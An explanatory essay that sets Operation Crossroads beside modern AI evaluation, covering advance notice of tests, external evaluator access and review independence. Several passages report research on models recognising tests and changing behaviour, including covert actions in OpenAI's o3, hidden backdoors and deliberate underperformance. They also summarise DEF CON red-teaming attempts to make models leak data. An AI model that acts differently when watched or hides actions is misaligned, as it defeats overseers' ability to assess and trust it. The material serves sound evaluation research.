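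The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy* shows that newspapers as far away as New Zealand carried the scientists' views. The scientists could publish a standard before the result only because the government had given them months of notice. But neither the Army nor the Navy had agreed to abide by that standard.

### Six months of criticism

According to the National Security Archive, Admiral King originally wanted tight secrecy about the details because he expected so much public interest. Secrecy would have spared the Navy a good deal of trouble. Delgado, in *The Archeology of the Atomic Bomb*, describes complaints about almost every part of the plan. Senator Scott Lucas called it a "grandiose display of atomic destruction" and suggested using the ships as temporary homes for veterans. Others tried to save the battleship *New York* as a war memorial. An eleven-year-old boy asked for a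 patrol boat to run on Lake Michigan with his friends.

One citizen objected that aircraft engineers test models in wind tunnels and that nobody needs to kill an elephant to study a drug. The citizen had no access to the secret discussions but made the same argument for smaller experiments as Oppenheimer. William Higinbotham, who chaired the scientists' federation, told Time that he did not "see much object" in the test. The federation's council also thought it unwise to draw the world's attention to American military preparations just as the United Nations was beginning to discuss controlling atomic energy.

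The criticism had some effect on the plan. Blandy added animals to satisfy the scientists, but this prompted new protests, including proposals to put convicted war criminals on the ships instead. Congress capped the number of American combat ships at 33 in response to public dislike of destroying valuable vessels. The cap probably made little difference to the tests, because it did not cover transports or landing craft, and Delgado counts only 28 American ships in the fleet that clearly fell under it.

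As criticism grew, the Navy stepped up its already very large publicity campaign, which stressed the defensive purpose of the tests. In February it asked news organisations to form a Civilian Press Committee, which helped choose the correspondents for Bikini, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Blandy gave press conferences and appeared on a national radio programme for young people, and his staff sent form letters to people who had written to protest.

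Blandy told the Senate in March that the target ships had cost $450 million to build. In April he added that most were now worth only their scrap value, and that the whole operation would probably cost no more than one large new ship. The National Security Archive's later figure of $2.2 billion in 2016 dollars is roughly $180 million in 1946 dollars, well above the Federation's price for a battleship. Blandy's estimate looks low, though the two may not cover the same things.

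Some of the public's fears did need correcting, such as Senator McMahon's worry that an underwater explosion might set off a chain reaction in the ocean. But the Navy also tried to dispel the "myth" that Crossroads was a contest between the Army Air Forces and the Navy. That correction was misleading, because the two services had spent months bargaining over the layout and the fuel. Advance notice gave critics time to find faults in the plan, but it also let the organisers influence what people expected to see.

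### AlphaGo, DEF CON and the Mathematical Olympiad

AI developers have occasionally announced a test and its terms in advance. In January 2016 Google DeepMind revealed that AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in a private match the previous October. It also announced a public match in March against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. The two sides agreed beforehand on the number of games, the time limits, a $1 million prize and other terms. Lee expected to win comfortably, but AlphaGo beat him 4–1. There could be no dispute about which measurement mattered, because the rules of Go determine who has won.

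If AlphaGo had lost to Fan, the public might have heard nothing until DeepMind had a stronger version, but DeepMind could not have hidden a loss to Lee. Still, DeepMind challenged Lee only after AlphaGo had beaten Fan in private, so it controlled when the program would face a public test.

The red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023 was more like Crossroads. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The White House announced the event three months ahead, and more than 2,200 people took part in 50-minute sessions. They tried to make language models from eight companies misbehave, for example by stating falsehoods or revealing a hidden credit card number. The organisers awarded points for successful attacks but did not say how many successes would mean that a model was unsafe, so no company could fail. Setting such a threshold matters much more when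 a company wants to tell the public that its model passed than when the purpose is to discover unknown flaws. Discovering them was part of the purpose at DEF CON and for the engineers at Bikini, and a newly found flaw is useful whatever the total.

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad led to an open dispute about what a company should announce and when. The organisers of this yearly contest for school pupils set the dates, rules and marking scale well in advance but keep the six problems secret until the day. OpenAI and Google both tried AI models on the 2025 problems. Each model solved five and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

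OpenAI published its result on Saturday 19 July and Google on the following Monday. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said Google had waited because the Olympiad's board had asked companies to hold their results until experts had verified them. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* puts OpenAI's announcement just after the closing ceremony, but a second-hand report in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* puts it before. According to that report, the organisers had wanted companies to wait a week so as not to draw attention away from the pupils. The same page quotes a contest coordinator, who said the jury and coordinators generally found OpenAI's conduct "rude and inappropriate".

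The more serious problem was that the public did not know beforehand which companies would enter, which systems they would use or how many attempts each would make. A company whose model did badly could have said nothing. OpenAI said its model had worked under the pupils' conditions, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet. But Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including their computing power and any human help. One of the volunteer graders, writing in *IMO 2025* (2025), disputed claims that the Olympiad had officially graded the AI solutions. The Sizzle reports that Terence Tao, a former gold medallist, advised caution about comparing results when the competing teams had chosen their own test methods.

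Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* notes that AI models often write several solutions and submit the one they rate highest. Human contestants would probably also do better if several of them worked separately and handed in the best answer. This kind of selection is less troubling than the ten private attempts in the example above, because the model has to choose without seeing the marks, and recognising its own best proof is a useful ability. But readers need to know how many solutions the model wrote before they can compare it with a pupil who wrote one.

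One outsider, a writer at Epoch AI, did set a standard before the contest by explaining what various results would imply about progress in AI. The writer's later article, *We Didn't Learn Much from the IMO*, concluded that the actual result implied rather little. Five of the problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, or nearly solve, and the sixth was so hard that failing it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. AI has since gone far beyond Olympiad mathematics, but at the time "gold medal" suggested a bigger advance than the problems could have shown.

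### Preparing for a known test

The strongest reason not to announce a test in advance is that the people being tested can prepare, as the Navy did at Bikini. Workers put the target ships "in the best possible material condition", according to Delgado, and reinforced a patch on the battleship *Pennsylvania* where a torpedo had holed it in 1945. The repairs made sense because ships leak and nobody would be aboard to run the pumps. Without them, an engineer could not have told a leak caused by the bomb from an old one. But the repairs may also have made some of these worn-out ships more watertight than they would have been in service.

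An AI developer can prepare for an announced test by training its model on similar questions or by adding a safeguard against the specific misuse the testers plan to try. This does no harm if the model improves as much in ordinary use as it does on the test. If it improves only on the test, the score is misleading, and the testers may be unable to tell which has happened.

A published method can distort results even if nobody means to cheat. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include descriptions of the tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Deckenbach et al., 2026) found that models which learn about evaluations in training may behave more safely as a result, even when they never mention suspecting a test. A detailed announcement could therefore change the behaviour that the test was meant to measure.

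### Models that recognise a test

Many models can tell a test from ordinary use without any announcement. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation seemed to serve a practical need. A model's score is the chance that it will rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real work, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

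These figures probably exaggerate how often models notice tests in practice, because the researchers asked the models outright. Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. They also took their examples of real use from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

Recognizing a test is a problem only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study, identified a pattern of internal activity linked to test awareness, then strengthened or weakened it while models handled harmful requests. Qwen3 normally carried out about 20% of the harmful tasks in realistic scenarios, but about 42% when made less aware of being in a test. QwQ changed in the opposite direction. Its rate rose from 36% to 56% when it was made more aware, perhaps because it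 assumed that a simulated action would hurt nobody. A tester therefore can't correct a model's score without knowing how test awareness affects that model's behavior.

Knecht and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects by a different method. They inserted or removed remarks about being in a test in the written reasoning of eight models, using four sets of 500 questions on subjects such as safety and moral dilemmas. Inserting a remark a third of the way through the reasoning hardly changed the answers. Inserting one at the very start had more effect on political questions, raising the share of noncommittal answers by about 11 percentage points. The models may often have settled on an answer before they mentioned a test, in which case the remark would not have influenced it. The experiment also could not detect a suspicion of being tested that a model never wrote down.

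Bharadwaj summarises a less reassuring study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute. It found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

Anthropic has looked for unstated test awareness by training a system to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. It used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that signs of test awareness appeared more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The method also gave false alarms about 4% of the time on ordinary use, so a result just above 5% would mean little. But testers who rely only on written reasoning evidently miss some cases.

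According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

### Held-out and unannounced tests

One remedy is to announce the test but keep the questions secret until the model has answered, as the Olympiad already does for its human contestants. This prevents a developer from training on the exact questions while leaving the date and the criterion public. But testers usually have to send the questions through the developer's own computers, so they may not be able to reuse them. Outsiders also have to trust whoever holds the questions until they are published.

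Testers can also keep the date secret, which makes last-minute tuning difficult. But if the developer runs the test, it can drop bad results without telling anyone, and the ten private attempts become possible again. An outside body could avoid this by announcing a programme of tests without the individual dates. It might say that it will test a company's models ten times in the coming year, leave its questions and criteria with a third party, and publish every result at the end. Readers who saw one impressive result out of ten would then know that a model with a 10% chance of success would do about as well.

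None of this would stop a model from recognising the test, because the models that Li and colleagues studied had no advance notice and relied on the content of the conversations. Testers would have to make the test look more like ordinary use, for example by taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having the new model write its own. Li and colleagues checked this technique by replacing up to nine messages at the end of each conversation. Models still rated conversations differently depending on which company's model had written the original, so real conversations can also contain misleading clues. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same family of models where possible, and publishing test results alongside a measure of how easily models recognise the test.

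## What observers could and could not see

Advance notice brought more than a hundred reporters to Bikini. Most watched the first explosion from at least 18 miles away, and many reported their verdicts before seeing a damaged ship up close. They had not seen enough to judge the test. Outside evaluators of AI models can have the same problem, because a company may invite them to test a model but withhold what they need to interpret the results.

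### Able from the press ships

Colonel Lyle Seeman, an aide to General Groves, watched Able from a ship 20.4 miles from the explosion. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his report, the heat, blast and sound were "only faintly perceptible", and only to someone who knew roughly when to expect them. At that distance the sound takes about a minute and a half to arrive. David Bradley, who later wrote *No Place to Hide*, a book about the tests, was also miles away. "We saw no flash through our goggles, and felt no impact," he wrote in a log that Dartmouth's Rauner Library holds. Seeman complained that a cloud had obscured the mushroom, but Colonel Gee, an Army engineer on another ship about as far away, saw the mushroom clearly.

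Many people at home had expected something much worse. Newsweek's *Breath-Holding Before a Blast* reported that thousands of people in Los Angeles, 4,000 miles from Bikini, planned to picnic in the mountains on the day of the test in case it caused a tidal wave, though most scientists ridiculed the idea.

William Mitchel, a member of the task force's press staff, wrote in the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine that reporters filed about 290,000 words on the day of the test, roughly 12% of everything they sent between 10 May and 31 July. From 18 miles away, he wrote, they could do little more than describe the cloud and list the ships that reconnaissance planes had reported sunk. Within eight hours the press ship anchored at the edge of the lagoon, six or seven miles from the centre of the fleet, and the reporters could make out silhouettes and a few fires. They toured the fleet the next day and saw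 how badly the explosion had wrecked the upper parts of ships that were still afloat.

By then the main headlines had appeared. The New York Times counted two ships sunk, one capsized and eighteen damaged, according to Delgado. On 3 July the Evening Star carried the Navy's revised count of 59 out of 73 major ships damaged or sunk. Five had sunk and nine more were heavily damaged. Some experienced correspondents had told their editors that it was too early to judge. Others had filed what Mitchel calls "not-so-much" stories, after a remark attributed to a Soviet observer, and he says many did not change their account even after touring the ships.

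Mitchel had an interest in blaming the press, since he worked for the task force, which had chosen where to put the press ship and supplied the early list of sinkings. Senior naval officers had also encouraged everyone to notice how many ships were afloat. But he was right that a careful reporter would have waited a day.

Two radio correspondents at Kwajalein, 240 miles from the explosion, made matters worse by reporting that the bomb had gone off three seconds early and a mile and a half too high. Mitchel calls this completely false and thinks it did more than any other story to convince Americans that the bomb had fizzled. The figures should have made an editor suspicious, because to fall a mile and a half in three seconds the bomb would have had to average 1,800 miles an hour, nearly twice the speed it could have reached by falling 30,000 feet without air resistance. Delgado gives the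 height of the burst as 518 feet, three feet above the planned height.

The reporters at Bikini generally concluded that the atomic bomb was "just another weapon". The Department of Energy attributes the observers' disappointment to their extravagant expectations, their distance from the blast and the fact that the bomb missed its target.

### The bombing error

The bomb burst 2,130 feet from the *Nevada* and almost directly above the transport *Gilliam*, which carried some of the engineers' most important instruments and sank almost at once. Many of the surviving instruments were too far from the burst to measure it properly. Blandy told the Joint Chiefs that the "unexpected position of burst" and a mistake with the timing signals had caused the loss of some records. The National Security Archive considers the loss much more serious than he implied.

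Wellerstein (2016), in *Operation Crossroads at 70*, calls the scientific observations from Able largely useless, which seems too harsh. The bomb missed its target, ruining many measurements of pressure and radiation close to the burst, but engineers could still work out where it had gone off, measure the distance to each ship and inspect the damage. Divers also went down to the *Gilliam* from 7 July to recover its gauges.

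The official investigation did not determine the cause. Paul Tibbets, who had flown the plane that bombed Hiroshima and was in charge of the atomic bombing group, blamed the crew. He said they had used the wrong weather information and ignored attempts to correct it. According to Wellerstein, Tibbets repeated the drop twice with dummy bombs. The one dropped with the right information landed close to the target, and the one dropped with the wrong information missed by nearly as much as the real bomb had.

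The Army Air Forces preferred to blame the bomb. General Thomas Power told Admiral Parsons that photographs would show that the plane had been in exactly the right position and that the bomb was "a poor one". The bomb's shape did make it difficult to aim, and some experts still think its tail caused the miss. But Colonel Austin Betts, an observer for the Manhattan Project, wrote that the photographs showed no appreciable wobble. Wellerstein finds Tibbets's account the most plausible, and Tibbets tested it, which counts in its favor. Wellerstein thinks the Air Forces accepted "undetermined" to protect the crew.

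A hundred reporters could see that the bomb had missed, so the error was impossible to hide, but they couldn't find out why it had missed. They would have needed the crew's weather data and the details of how the bomb fell, and Groves was unwilling to share the full ballistic information.

### Dead crews on floating ships

In February 1946, a group of scientists predicted how a count of sunken ships would mislead people. A large ship about a mile from the explosion might escape sinking, they wrote, while radiation killed everyone aboard, so that "only a ghost ship would remain". The animals that Blandy added to the target fleet made it possible to check this prediction.

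About 90% of the animals survived the Able explosion. But Blandy reported to the Joint Chiefs that the recovered animals would suffer severe radiation illness and most would die. On 15 July the Associated Press quoted an officer who said animals with normal blood counts one day would "drop off the next day". A count of the living animals on 2 July would have been very reassuring, as would a count of the ships still afloat.

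The Joint Chiefs' Evaluation Board, which assessed the tests for the military under the physicist Karl Compton, also found evidence, described in its preliminary report, that people inside the badly damaged ships would have received a lethal dose of radiation. In a later, top-secret message, the Board concluded that gamma rays and neutrons from the first flash would have killed the crew of every ship within a mile, leaving the ships inoperative.

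Others were more cautious about the distance. A Major Young predicted "high casualties" among unprotected people within a mile. Seeman thought the heat and radiation would have killed anyone exposed within 1,000 yards, and that the danger to others would have depended on their shielding. The Board's mile is therefore probably best read as the outer limit within which a ship would have lost too much of its crew to fight. But all three accounts agree that a ship could stay afloat and lose much of its crew.

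Newspaper readers could have learned this quite early. On 5 July the Pittsburgh Press ran the headline "Most animals survive A-bomb", with a second line reading "But crews would have died at Bikini". A week later it reported the Board's preliminary finding that no single explosion had ever damaged so many ships. But these reports came after the first wave of headlines, and most coverage still focused on the blast. The Able test left the submarine *Skate* with a ten-foot dent in its conning tower. The Pittsburgh Press reported on 8 July that Blandy would not attribute the dent to the bomb and suggested that an aircraft engine might have hit the submarine. Delgado describes the *Skate* as effectively wrecked.

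Few reporters were near Bikini while the animals were dying. Shead, a correspondent for the WNU news service, wrote that several reporters had asked to stay between the two tests, but that the Navy refused and sent the whole press group to Kwajalein. From there they flew out or stayed aboard the press ship, which went to Pearl Harbor for minor repairs. About a third of the press corps did not return for Baker, the test that contaminated most of the fleet.

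A little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence of a floating ship was. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an observer starts with a 50% belief that radiation would have killed the crew of a particular ship. Suppose also that a ship stays afloat 80% of the time when its crew would have died, and 90% of the time when its crew would have lived. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the chance of a dead crew once the observer sees the ship afloat:

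(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.85 ≈ 47%

Seeing the ship afloat changes the observer's belief by only three percentage points, because the ship is nearly as likely to be afloat in one case as in the other. A hundred more reporters would not change that belief any further, since they would all see the same ship.

Suppose the observer also learns that the animals on board died of radiation. Assume this happens on 90% of ships whose crews would have died and on 10% of the others, and that, given the crew's fate, it doesn't depend on whether the ship floats. The observer's belief that the crew would have died then rises from 47% to about 89%. Observers would have learned more about the crew's fate from one sick animal with a known position on the ship than from everything they could see from the *Appalachian*.

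### Public opinion before and after Bikini

Researchers surveyed Americans about the bomb in June 1946, just before Able, and again in August, after Baker. A committee of the Social Science Research Council had proposed the study, and Cornell University administered the money. The researchers combined ordinary polling with intensive interviews in which people explained their answers. *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs* (Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues, 1947) contains the full nationwide findings. Eberhart (1947) summarised the interviews for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

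Many people told the interviewers they were surprised the bombs had not sunk more ships. But the tests did not change the general belief that the atomic bomb was unlike any other weapon. Only about 1% said people had exaggerated the danger. By August, 98% of Americans had heard of the bomb, although a third could not say even in general terms what the United Nations was for.

William Laurence of the New York Times had seen the Trinity test, the bombing of Nagasaki and both Bikini explosions. He wrote that the world had stood in awe of the bomb before Bikini, and that most of that feeling had since given way to relief. He thought the average citizen had expected one bomb to sink the whole fleet and was only too eager to conclude that it was just another weapon.

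The surveys are better evidence than one reporter's impression, though Laurence was right that people were fairly calm. Half of those interviewed said they were not at all worried about the bomb, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. If Bikini had caused this calm by making the bomb look ordinary, the unworried should have said that the bomb posed little threat. Only about one in seven of them gave any reason of that kind, such as the American monopoly or a future defence. Most of the others said they could do nothing about it, were too busy, or thought it was a matter for the government. One person accepted that the bomb could destroy whole cities but was content to "let the government worry about it".

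Interviewers also asked how soon other countries could make the bomb and whether the United States could develop a defence against it. Most people who answered the first question thought it would not take long. Well over a third believed that America would find a defence before anyone else had the bomb, while a quarter said no defence existed. Eberhart attributed this optimism to faith in American science, and many well-informed people shared it. Crossroads did not test any defence, so watching it could hardly have corrected their belief that America would find one.

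Any change between June and August is hard to attribute to the tests. The researchers had no comparison group that had missed the news from Bikini, and the United Nations was debating control of the bomb during the same weeks. Both explosions also took place between the two surveys. The Department of Energy quotes a historian who thought that Baker "helped restore respect for the power of the bomb". If so, that respect may have fallen after Able and recovered by August, and the surveys would not have captured it.

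The tests may also have reached fewer people than the publicity suggests. Only a third of those interviewed remembered seeing any film or newsreel of the bomb. Those who had seen one often said it gave them their best idea of how destructive the bomb was, but few got most of their information from film.

### What an AI evaluator can establish at each level of access

An evaluator who asks a released AI model for help with a biological weapon will usually get a refusal. The refusal alone doesn't reveal its cause, just as a ship still afloat after a test could be in very different conditions. The model may not know the answer, it may have learned in training to withhold it, or a separate filter may have blocked the request. What the evaluator can conclude depends on which of these explanations their access lets them rule out.

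*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. In black-box access, evaluators send questions and read the output. Grey-box access also gives them some internal information and lets them retrain the model on chosen examples. White-box access gives them full access to the model's internal workings. Each level contains several smaller steps.

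An evaluator who can only query a model, as a customer would, can prove that it has a dangerous ability by getting it to do something dangerous. The evaluator cannot prove that the ability is absent, because safeguards may be hiding it and usage limits may prevent the evaluator from asking enough questions. If the model is already on sale, the finding also comes too late to affect the decision to release it.

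A developer can give the evaluator a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse, and switch off the filters around it. If this version also fails a task, refusal does not explain the failure. The evaluator can also compare it with the ordinary version to measure how much protection the safeguards add.

**Reasoning text.** Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An evaluator who can read the raw text may find that a model knew the answer and chose not to give it, or that it suspected it was being tested. This helps distinguish inability from deliberate underperformance, as long as the model writes down what is influencing it.

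Retraining a model on a small set of examples can bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal, which gives evaluators a better idea of what a determined user could achieve. Some evaluators can also see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who tries 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.999^100), and one who tries 1,000 times still has a 37% chance. With the probabilities, the evaluator can estimate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear.

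**Internal workings.** The deepest access lets an evaluator read and alter the activity inside a model as it runs. This helps find backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger could question the model for months without finding it. This access can also reveal that a model suspects it is being tested, even if it never says so. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's tests of its model Mythos Preview, in which the model wrote that it might be in a test 0.8% of the time, while its internal activity suggested this suspicion 6.5% of the time.

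**Documents and staff.** An evaluator can use information about the training data to judge which dangerous subjects the model has probably learned. The developer's own test reports may reveal a weakness the evaluator would not have thought to look for. Staff can answer questions that the documents leave open, and can at least say whether the company has seen a contrary result. OpenAI once told METR, the non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own, but METR would have needed the internal results to check this.

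Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators cannot always substitute one kind of access for another. A complete description of the training data may not reveal a backdoor, and a week is too short to read thousands of pages of internal reports. But some combinations save time. For example, an evaluator who can see the model's output probabilities needs fewer attempts to get a reliable estimate.

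### Access and time in 2026

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. It doesn't specify exactly what that means, but it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often got much less time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

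An evaluator with a few days can run tests it has already built and look for obvious weaknesses. It usually can't design a new test for an unfamiliar ability or rerun one that broke. If the model does poorly in such a short trial, the evaluator may just not have had time to find the right set-up. With a longer trial, the developer may have to delay the release, or may keep changing the model so that the evaluator ends up testing an outdated version.

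As of January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators typically had black-box access before release, sometimes with the reasoning text. OpenAI and Anthropic had occasionally gone further, giving the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters and documented weaknesses. But no outside evaluator had tested a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) with full white-box access. No leading company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days or disclosed more than an outline of its training data. The researchers relied on public records, so companies may have given more in private.

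Apollo Research argues that this is no longer enough, because models increasingly recognise tests. In a joint project with OpenAI, it edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 and counted covert actions, in which the model hides something from the people overseeing it. Removing remarks about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, adding such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. These effects are much larger than those Knecht and colleagues found with questions about safety and moral dilemmas, perhaps because the o3 tests measured actions rather than opinions. Ordinary customers could not have run either experiment, because they cannot edit a model's reasoning.

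Apollo Research goes too far when it concludes that evaluators must assume test awareness is always present and always affects the result. Some models change their behaviour very little, and QwQ became more willing to carry out harmful tasks when researchers made it more aware of a test. But an evaluator with only black-box access cannot tell how test awareness affects the model it is testing, which is a good enough reason to want more access. Apollo Research also has a commercial interest here, since evaluation is its business.

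Its most persuasive proposal is that if a company's own staff needed a certain kind of access to assess a model, outside evaluators should get equivalent access unless the company can show that they don't need it. Anthropic, for instance, suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found that some kinds of misbehaviour increased. If a company considers such a check necessary for its own assessment, it will struggle to explain why outside evaluators don't need it.

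### The security objection

Developers can reply that employees and outsiders do not pose the same risk. An evaluator may work for several competing companies and carry what it learns from one to another, even without meaning to. It may also have weaker security than the developer, making it an easier target for thieves.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report supported by Google and written after consulting 39 experts, covers these risks. They include theft of the model, reconstruction of the methods behind it, tampering, attacks on safeguards, accidental leaks, stolen passwords and access that remains open after the work has ended. It notes that some of the threats are hypothetical and that many of its examples did not involve evaluators. One that comes close is Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved researchers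 in February 2023, after which the full model appeared on a public file-sharing network and Meta could not get it back.

Even limited access carries some risk. Someone who can ask a model enough questions can use the answers to train an imitation, and researchers have worked out parts of a model's internal structure from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. But paying customers can already ask enormous numbers of questions, so refusing to let a few known evaluators do the same protects very little. Handing over the weights is much riskier, because a thief needs only one copy to run the model.

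Evaluators can do most white-box tests without holding a copy of the model. Charnock and colleagues propose that the model stay on the developer's computers while evaluators either send instructions through a controlled connection or work at the developer's offices. The developer can restrict each person to the information needed for the job, log what they do and close their accounts automatically on an agreed date. Confidentiality agreements and staff vetting would add some protection, as they do in other industries. Secure hardware or cryptography could let an evaluator check a model without seeing its secrets, but these methods are still cumbersome for very large models.

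Observation was easier to reconcile with secrecy at Crossroads than it is in AI testing. According to Mitchel, reporters could write about whatever they saw, without censorship, although officials reviewed photographs and kept everything about the bomb's design secret. This worked because the reporters needed to examine the ships, while the main secret was inside the bomb. An AI evaluator often most needs to examine the internal workings that the company most wants to protect.

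Keeping the model on the developer's computers therefore solves much of the security problem but makes the evaluation less independent. The evaluator has to trust that the company has provided access to the right version, with the safeguards on or off as promised. Reporters on the *Appalachian* similarly relied on the task force for the first list of sunken ships, but they could tour the fleet the next day.

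## The civilian review panel and what makes a reviewer independent

Most newspaper readers had to rely on others to judge the damage at Bikini. Admiral Blandy at first wanted an all-Navy board to do this. Senator McMahon protested to Truman that the Navy should not have sole charge of tests on which its own survival might depend. Truman acknowledged reports that the tests were "not going to be entirely on the level" and imposed a civilian panel to "convince the public it was objective".

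Truman was describing an effect on an audience. A panel can have that effect by being objective or just by looking objective, and the audience may have no way to tell the difference.

### The Commission and the Board

Truman's panel was the President's Evaluation Commission. The military had its own reviewers, the Joint Chiefs' Evaluation Board. On 11 January 1946, the Joint Chiefs ordered Blandy to run the tests and told him they would appoint the Board as a separate agency answering directly to them. Joint Task Force One's *Technical Report of Operation Crossroads* (1946) lists the members and duties of both bodies.

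| | President's Evaluation Commission | Joint Chiefs' Evaluation Board |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | Truman | The Secretaries of War and the Navy (civilians) and the Joint Chiefs (officers) |
| Members during the tests | Four members of Congress and five other civilians | Three civilians and four officers |
| Chairman | Senator Carl Hatch of New Mexico | Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology |
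| Duties | Cooperate with the two services in conducting the tests, study them and report to Truman | Advise Blandy on planning, then evaluate the results for the Joint Chiefs |
| First report on Able | 11 July | 11 July |
| First report on Baker | 29 July | 2 August |

McMahon had suggested the Commission to Truman because he thought a group of able and impartial civilians would greatly increase public confidence in the tests. Truman announced the members on 30 March. Besides Hatch, they included Senator Leverett Saltonstall, Representatives Walter Andrews and Chet Holifield, and Edward Condon, a physicist who directed the National Bureau of Standards. They also included William Newell, who ran the Bath Iron Works, a shipyard that had built destroyers for the Navy, and Fred Searls, a mining engineer who advised the Secretary of State.

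The last two members were Compton and Bradley Dewey, the head of a chemical company. They were also the chairman and vice-chairman of the Board, so the two groups' opinions were not fully independent, even though they reported separately. The Board's third civilian, Thomas Farrell, had until recently been a major general in the Manhattan Project. Its officers were two generals and two admirals, so at least neither service had a majority.

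The Board also had to evaluate tests it had helped plan. It met Blandy's staff several times before Able, made suggestions about the target ships and asked how strong their hulls were. This work gave its members expert knowledge of the plan and made them partly responsible for any faults in it.

### What the reviewers saw and reported

The Commission received its first briefing on the day Truman announced it. Rivero (1946), in *Minutes of Meeting of the President's Evaluation commission*, recorded a Saturday morning session with Blandy's staff at the Navy Department. The members therefore learned about the tests from the people running them. At this meeting, Oppenheimer, then a member, asked whether models could replace real ships.

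The Board flew to Bikini and inspected target ships just before Able, so its members had seen them undamaged. They watched the explosion from an aircraft twenty miles away and almost immediately flew to within nine miles for a brief look. Some Commission members were in aircraft and others on ships. For Baker, seven Commission members watched from the *Haven*, a support ship eleven miles from the explosion, while four Board members were eight miles away at an altitude of 7,500 feet. The Commission joined the Board on inspection trips and in conferences, but the two groups did not try to coordinate their conclusions.

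The Board's preliminary report on Able praised the task force for its "excellent performance". It noted that the bomb had missed by 1,500 to 2,000 feet but, as the National Security Archive observes, did not dwell on the error. It was much franker about the damage to the ships. Those within half a mile had "badly wrecked" superstructures, and the Board thought the major warships among them would "unquestionably" have been out of action. The carrier *Independence* was a wreck, and one ship two miles from the explosion had caught fire. The report also contained the warning about lethal radiation inside damaged ships.

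The Board reported that four days after Baker, inspection parties still could not safely spend any useful length of time aboard the ships at the centre of the target area. In a top-secret message, it compared the contaminated ships to "radioactive stoves" that would have burned everyone aboard. In the same message, the Board urged the United States to keep producing atomic material as long as an enemy could use the bomb against it. This advice was within the Board's remit because the Joint Chiefs had asked for the strategic implications of the tests, but no measurement at Bikini could have settled whether the United States should keep producing the material.

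The Commission sent its reports to Truman through Hatch, and the White House released them. According to Joint Task Force One, the Commission commended Blandy for how he carried out the tests.

### Oppenheimer's resignation and the limits of the remit

The March briefing left Oppenheimer with more doubts, which he put in the letter to Truman that called the question of ships "trivial". He resigned from the Commission a few days later. Truman took the criticism badly. In a note to Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, he called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" and recalled Oppenheimer wringing his hands at an earlier meeting.

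The White House did not announce Oppenheimer's resignation for several months. He left between the briefing on 30 March and the Able test on 1 July, so the delay must have covered part of the public argument over the tests, the tests themselves, or both. Meanwhile, anyone who knew only the official list would have thought that the most famous atomic scientist in the country was helping to review Crossroads. The White House may have had an innocent reason for the delay, but a panel meant to reassure the public benefits from a famous member's name, and it loses credibility as well as the name if people learn why he left. Representative Andrew May, the vice-chairman, also resigned before Able.

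By the time the Commission first met, little was left for it to change. The Joint Chiefs had set the objectives, Blandy had chosen the site and named the major target ships, the Navy had moved the islanders, and Truman had fixed the new date. On 12 April Truman issued a statement approving the plans, to remove any doubt about his confidence in the tests. The Commission did not elect its chairman until 3 May or receive its instructions until 18 May. Those instructions let it make recommendations but gave it no authority to postpone, redesign or stop the tests. In April Senator James Huffman had introduced a resolution asking the president to cancel them, but it died in committee.

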